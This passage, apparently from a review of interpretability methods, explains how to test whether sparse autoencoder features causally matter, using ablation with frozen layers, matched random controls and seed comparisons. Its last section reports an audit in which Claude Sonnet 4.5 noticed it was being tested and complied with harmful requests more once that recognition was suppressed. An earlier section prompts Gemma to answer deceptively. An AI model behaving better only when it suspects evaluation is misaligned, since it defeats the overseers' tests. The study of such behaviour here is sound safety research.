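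A researcher can test whether suppressing features affects the loss through attention patterns by suppressing the same features twice, once with the patterns frozen and once with them free to change. If the two losses differ, some of the effect passes through the attention patterns.

### Features that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still misrepresent the sequence of steps. Suppose layer 1 computes a quantity B that is either 0 or 4, and layer 2 uses it to compute $C = \text{ReLU}(B - 1)$, which is either 0 or 3. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each step, but a single layer 1 feature with an activation of 4 can write both quantities, using decoder weights of 1 for B and 0.75 for C.

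Training favours the shortcut. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use grows with each feature's activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. For the single feature, that product is

$$4 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 0.75^2} = 5,$$

while two separate features with decoder weights of 1 have products of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. (The penalty also passes each product through a function that levels off, but the single feature remains cheaper.) The graph then shows C coming directly from the layer 1 feature, with no step from B to C.

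Suppression can reveal the mistake if the patch ends early enough for the original model to compute C. If the researcher removes B from layer 1's output and runs the original layer 2, C falls from 3 to 0, whereas the graph implies that it should stay at 3. But if the researcher holds both layers at their edited outputs, the patch itself sets C to 0, so the result doesn't show how the original layer 2 would respond.

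Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, with Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If the model works through those layer-by-layer steps, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

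### Carried forward or newly computed

Where to suppress a feature also depends on whether a layer computes it or receives it from earlier layers, because editing one MLP's output does not remove what the residual stream already carried. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, estimate which case applies by testing how well a linear map predicts the later feature from an earlier state of the stream.

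They record the stream at layers $l$ and $l + k$ for the same token, over ordinary text, and fit a map $T$ and a constant $b$ that predict the later vector from the earlier one. For each SAE feature at the later layer, with decoder direction $d$, they compare

$$a_{\text{true}} = d \cdot v_{l+k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_{\text{pred}} = d \cdot (T v_l + b).$$

The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true value that the prediction explains. A score near 1 suggests that the stream carried the feature forward, and a low score suggests that the layers in between computed it.

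In Gemma-2-2B, many features at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when predicted from one or four layers earlier. Fewer reached that score over longer distances, and scores were generally lower at layer 20 than at layer 10. Szablewski and Masiak also estimate that, of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, 2,198 take part in this linear transport to layer 10 over one layer and 1,291 over ten.

As a causal check, they replaced the later vector with its prediction at five of 256 tokens. Predictions across ten layers raised perplexity 7.1% as much as zeroing the vector did, and predictions across fewer than five layers raised it less than 1.2% as much. These percentages make the damage look small because zeroing the vector is extremely destructive. The check replaces the whole vector, so it can't confirm the result for any one feature.

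A high $R^2$ can mislead because it measures how well a linear rule predicts a later feature, not whether that feature was carried over from an earlier layer. Suppose a layer computes a new feature, $\text{ReLU}(x - 3)$, from an input $x$. If $x$ is only ever 0 or 5, the feature is 0 or 2, and the linear rule $0.4x$ predicts it perfectly. If $x$ takes each whole value from 0 to 5 equally often, the best linear rule has an $R^2$ of only 0.69. The layer does the same computation in both cases, so testing on a narrow set of texts can make a new feature look as if it was carried over.

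A low score is also ambiguous. Szablewski and Masiak predict only from the same token, so a feature that attention copied unchanged from an earlier token would score low and look newly computed.

Freezing layers can show whether the residual stream carried an individual feature or the intervening layers computed it. The researcher removes the direction at layer $l$ that best predicts the later feature, and holds the outputs of every layer up to $l + k$ at their original values so that only the residual stream can carry the change. If the later feature falls about as much as it does when those layers are free to respond, the stream carried it. If it falls only when the layers are free to respond, they computed it.

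### Matching the question to the design

| Question | Design | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How much of an effect passes through a skip path, an error or a later layer? | Suppress the features with that route frozen, then with it free | The two losses, checked against the reverse experiment |
| Do the chosen features carry a particular fact? | Patch them from a counterfactual prompt, then patch everything else | Each change in margin against the change from a full swap |
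| Does the reconstruction error contain information the task needs? | Keep the error and replace the reconstruction with the mean activation | The loss from replacing the whole activation with its mean |
| Does a behaviour depend on the features? | Remove them from the full adapter | The full adapter |
| Can the features produce the behaviour without the other features? | Add them to a hybrid that has none | The hybrid alone |
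| Which features influence which others, given where the model attends? | Build an attribution graph | The graph's predictions against suppression in the original model |
| Does a feature act by changing where the model attends? | Suppress it with attention frozen, then free | The two losses |
| Did the residual stream carry a later feature forward? | Fit a transport operator, then remove the source with the layers between frozen | $R^2$, then the fall in the feature with those layers frozen and free |

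## Controls that tie an effect to the chosen features

Freezing can show which route an effect takes, but not whether the effect depends on the particular features the researcher suppressed. Any edit to an activation disturbs the layers that read it, so if accuracy on a task falls when a researcher suppresses nine features, suppressing nine unrelated ones might also have lowered it.

### Matched random features

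The usual check is to repeat the suppression with randomly chosen features. For a fair comparison, the random features must disturb the network about as much as the chosen ones. There should be equally many of them, and they should fire about as strongly and as often on the test inputs. The random features in the LSTR test may not have fired as often as the chosen ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports matched controls for the nine-feature result mentioned earlier. Each prompt in that task links pairs of words to labels, such as "produce" and "smell" to "find". The model must then give the right label when one of the pairs appears among distractors. The main test selected features that fired at the last token on at least 90% of examples and suppressed the whole set at that token, keeping the reconstruction error. The controls repeated this with 20 sets of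 other features, matched in number, firing frequency and average strength.

They repeated this for four tasks and three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Each cell gives the accuracy with the chosen features suppressed, then the average with matched random features suppressed:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE (a TopK variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
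| Label word pairs | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Complete rules about made-up words | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translate single words | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

The nine features are in the TopK column. Suppressing them lowers accuracy by 81.6 points, while suppressing nine matched features lowers it by 6.4, so about 75 points of the drop depend on which features the researchers chose. The control is especially important here because the test includes only questions the model normally gets right, so accuracy starts at 100% and any disturbance can only lower it.

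Comparing the edited model only with the unedited one would have been much less informative. The p-value for that comparison is below $10^{-300}$ in all twelve cases, including the ReLU copying result, where suppressing the chosen features lowered the score by 4.3 points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.7. With enough test questions, the effect of even a small general disturbance is statistically significant.

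Two edits can differ in total size even when their features are matched one by one. Suppose all nine features have an activation of 4 and unit-length directions. If the directions are at right angles, suppression subtracts a vector of length $4\sqrt{9} = 12$. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the length is $4\sqrt{9 + 72 \times 0.5} \approx 27$. Features that serve the same task may well point in similar directions, so a stricter control would also match the length of the summed vector. A difference in length seems unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points, but it could matter for the smaller gaps in the table.

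A researcher can also suppress the same features and run a different test. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, the edit that stopped Gemma 3 from producing French left its MMLU results intact, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the loss of French.

### Single-token features in six models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a matched test on a much larger scale. They studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, because what such a feature represents is hard to dispute. For the causal test, they picked features whose decoder direction aligned much more closely with one token's embedding than with any other. They set each feature to zero wherever it fired on ordinary web text and recorded the change in that token's logit. The controls were random features from the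 same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

The test covered every layer, or nearly every layer, of five models, plus one layer of GPT-2 small. Suppressing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than suppressing the controls in 178 of 208 layer tests:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 |
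| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 |

Cho and colleagues ran 208 tests at the 5% level, where about ten would come out significant by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the share of false discoveries. The problem is worse for anyone who tests thousands of features individually. For that case, Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a method that lets a researcher keep adding paired ablations and stop at any point without raising the false-positive rate.

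Part of the effect is almost automatic because Gemma models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. Removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding should therefore lower that token's logit, particularly near the output. To account for this, Cho and colleagues tried controls that resembled token embeddings as closely as the chosen features did, and the effect stayed significant in eight of the nine cases they checked.

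The choice of logit also limits what "necessary" can mean. When a feature for "apple" fires on the word "apple", the model is predicting the next word, so the test measures how strongly the feature promotes a second "apple", which is rarely the right continuation. A fall in that logit shows that the feature promotes its own token, but not that the model needs the feature to predict text well.

Most of the effects are small. Among features for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the 26,594 features tested, only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. The share was 38% for function words and 58% for numbers. A layer's result can be significant even if most of its single-token features hardly matter, because significance means that these features tend to matter more than the controls.

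The effect on the logit grows with depth. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last, a drop that cuts the token's odds by about 23%. Early features, however, caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers, partly because more layers follow them. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers have on average nine times as many layers after them as the last six.

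The choice of dictionary also matters, most clearly for Gemma-3-1B. In the table's two rows for this model, about a third of layers show a significant effect with the GemmaScope dictionary and nearly three quarters with the other SAE family. A researcher using only GemmaScope might have concluded that single-token features barely matter in this model.

Cho and colleagues draw a stronger contrast between LlamaScope and the other families. After ablation, they computed logits directly from the edited layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its old value (a drop from 10th to 18th would qualify). It did for 96–98% of features with LlamaScope, compared with 62–71% in most other cases. They interpret the high figure as redundancy, but no later layer has run at that point, so the features may have contributed little in the first place. The contrast could also come from the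 models, because LlamaScope covers only the two 8-billion-parameter models and the other families cover neither of them.

Cho and colleagues compared BatchTopK and GemmaScope features on the same models, using 627 pairs of features for the same token, and found that the BatchTopK features had larger effects. The two families use different rules to decide which features are active. A comparison at one layer that changed only this rule gave the opposite ranking, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference. That comparison had 142 features and a p-value of 0.036, which is weak evidence for ruling out any explanation.

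### Why association can pick the wrong features

Before suppressing anything, a researcher has to shortlist features, usually by scoring how closely their activations track the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that no such score can establish what an intervention will do.

Suppose features A and B are equally active on every prompt. A network that uses only A and one that uses only B then produce identical outputs, so both networks give the same results for every correlation and every probe (a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations). Yet suppressing A changes the output of only the first network. More generally, if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

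A researcher who has the network can get past this, because the gradient shows how the output responds to a small edit in any direction. The paper's main theorem compares the two approaches. Let $\rho$ be the effect that a linear probe predicts for an edit, and let $\alpha$ be the effect that the gradient gives, averaged over prompts. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{s}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{c}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{edit and sensitivity vary together}}.$$

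The curvature term appears when the output doesn't follow a straight line. For the earlier component $\text{ReLU}(x - 3)$, with $x$ equal to 0 or 5 equally often, the line through the two outputs has a slope of 0.4, but the local slopes are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. An edit that adds one unit to $x$ therefore gives $s = -0.1$.

The problem with A and B is omitted variables. If only B affects the output, a probe on A still has a slope of 1, but editing A has no effect, so $c$ is 1. The last term, $e$, matters for ablation because the size of the edit depends on how strongly the feature fires. This term is the covariance that made the true effect of a rare feature nearly five times the product of the averages in the earlier example.

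The researchers tested both kinds of prediction on four models, at one layer each, using ten tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. When suppressing a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored worse than guessing would, but this exaggerates its errors because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted exactly zero for any feature that never fired there. In three of the models, the probe's prediction was close to zero and the gradient's was not for around 30–37% of the features. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly fixed this problem but still overestimated the effects.

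Suppressing a feature with a high association score may have little effect on the output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Suppressing the feature with the highest score barely changed that. Suppressing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as long, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is an illustration and not further evidence.

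Gradients describe the effects of small edits, and their predictions were badly off for most features when the researchers steered with five times a feature's maximum activation. It is also partly circular to choose features by gradient and then present their large effect on the same prompts as a finding. The effect needs to hold on new prompts, as it did here for sets of up to ten features.

### A truth probe and the features behind the answer

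*Decodability is Not Causality* compares the two ways of choosing features on a single behaviour. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label true or false. An existing probe could decode from the model's activations whether a statement was true. The researchers ranked the layer 20 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False".

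Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but it means that the probe's geometry missed most of the features to which the answer was sensitive. The researchers then suppressed equal numbers of features that ranked high on both lists (shared), features that ranked high only for the probe, and random features, and counted how often the answer flipped:

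| Features suppressed | Main test, 16 features | Five seeds, 23 features | Held-out statements, 28 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With 54 shared features, the rate rose to 27%. The ranking held on statements not used to choose the features, though the advantage of the shared features shrank to 3.7 points.

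The researchers counted a flip as evidence only if the model still answered "True" or "False". It always did, which rules out gibberish. But this control doesn't rule out a crude push towards one answer, which is roughly what happened. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". Accuracy did not improve, so suppressing these features did not make the model honest. The researchers reasonably argue that this pattern is consistent with the features carrying positive evidence for "True".

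The random control is weaker than the one in the in-context learning experiments because the researchers matched only the number of features. With 16,384 features in the dictionary, most random picks would be inactive at the token being edited. The probe-only features are a better comparison, but they may have a similar problem, since ranking by direction ignores whether a feature ever fires. When the researchers chose 16 features using both the same probe and the activations, suppressing them flipped 17.6% of answers, more than suppressing the 16 shared features did. The probe's shortlist therefore seems to be poor at least partly because it ignored activation.

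### Correct directions that never fire

An SAE feature can have the right decoder direction yet never fire when its concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests this in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of those features well. For each of the 22, the researcher found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction and counted it as a recovery if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. The paper calls a recovered feature causally inert if it never fires when the true feature is present, because suppressing it then has no effect.

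| SAE | Recovered | Recovered but inert |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Deliberately degraded | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The relevant rates are the 9% and 17% in the table. The abstract's much higher figure for recovered features in a degraded SAE, 77%, is 17 of 22 best matches in an earlier run, and only one of those 17 passed the 0.90 bar.

All five inert matches have the same cause. The toy network saves space by giving some pairs of features opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. The recovery score ignores the sign of the cosine, so the SAE feature counts as a match for both members of the pair, but it fires only for the one it points towards. If the score had kept the sign, none of these five matches would have counted as recoveries. The result is therefore partly due to a flaw in the score, but it also shows that ablation and steering can disagree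 completely, because steering the SAE feature in the negative direction raised the output for the other member of the pair.

The toy result is unusually clear because the researcher knows exactly when each feature is present, so a wrong label can't explain a match that fails to fire. However, the rates depend on how this network packs its features and on the two SAEs used, so they don't show how common inert features are in a large model. In a check on GPT-2 small, the researcher had to estimate each concept's direction from 16 hand-written prompts and lower the match threshold to 0.5. Seven of 83 concepts passed, and one of the seven matches never fired. With so few cases and only estimated directions, that failure could come from a poor estimate of the concept's direction rather than a faulty feature.

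### Retraining the dictionary

If a feature belongs to the network and not just to one SAE training run, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should contain a counterpart with the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, the researcher trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and paired them one to one with features in each of the other four by how close their directions were, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

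Let $\delta$ be the change in the encoder's output from suppressing a feature, and $\delta'$ the change from suppressing its match. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \leq 0.25,$$

where the sums run over the test images. A match with an effect in the same direction but half as strong just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when the researcher shuffled the matches among trained features. A pass is therefore good evidence of a real counterpart, but in the worst setting about 88% of features had no single match with the same effect. Some of these features may have failed because the other SAE had split them into several.

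Similar directions are not enough for a pass, because the features also have to fire in the same places. At the edited layer, the same error measure for a pair of features works out as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\,\kappa,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\kappa$ is the cosine between their patterns of activation across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.98$, the error is 0.14 if $\kappa$ is 0.95, but 0.82 if $\kappa$ is 0.6. This quick calculation, which needs none of the later layers, predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting on the first set of test images.

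These are image encoders, and language models may behave differently. A small replication in *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post, suggests similar caution for language. With SAEs trained from three random seeds, suppressing the top 50 features caused drops of 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points, which vary by nearly a factor of two. The individual features changed from seed to seed, but the top five always included one for the second occurrence of a recently seen token.

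### Suppressing test recognition in Claude

AI developers have begun to use suppression when auditing their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which Anthropic believes was the first of its kind for a frontier language model. During training, Claude had become more likely to remark that it was being tested. Models rarely do anything harmful after saying this, so the safety tests might have underestimated how harmfully Claude would behave in real use.

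Anthropic trained an SAE on Claude's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activation grew most. One fires on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words such as "fake" and "suspicious". These features were selected because their activation increased, which doesn't by itself show that they influence how Claude behaves.

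The researchers then inhibited representations of this kind while the model ran. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they steered along both SAE features and directions taken from contrasting descriptions of a scenario as real or fictional. The result therefore doesn't test sparse features alone. According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Claude mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, mostly by complying with harmful requests or going along with leading scenarios. The increase varied with the scenario and with which direction the researchers inhibited.

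A rise in misbehaviour is ambiguous in the same way as a fall in accuracy. Claude may have complied more because it took the scenario to be real, or because the steering disturbed whatever normally makes it refuse. To tell these apart, researchers need to steer with random features at matched strength on the same scenarios and check whether misbehaviour rises as much.

Even with the strongest inhibition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned on these tests than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over those models. The experiment would understate that share if some recognition survived in duplicate features or the reconstruction error, and overstate it if the steering also weakened refusals directly.
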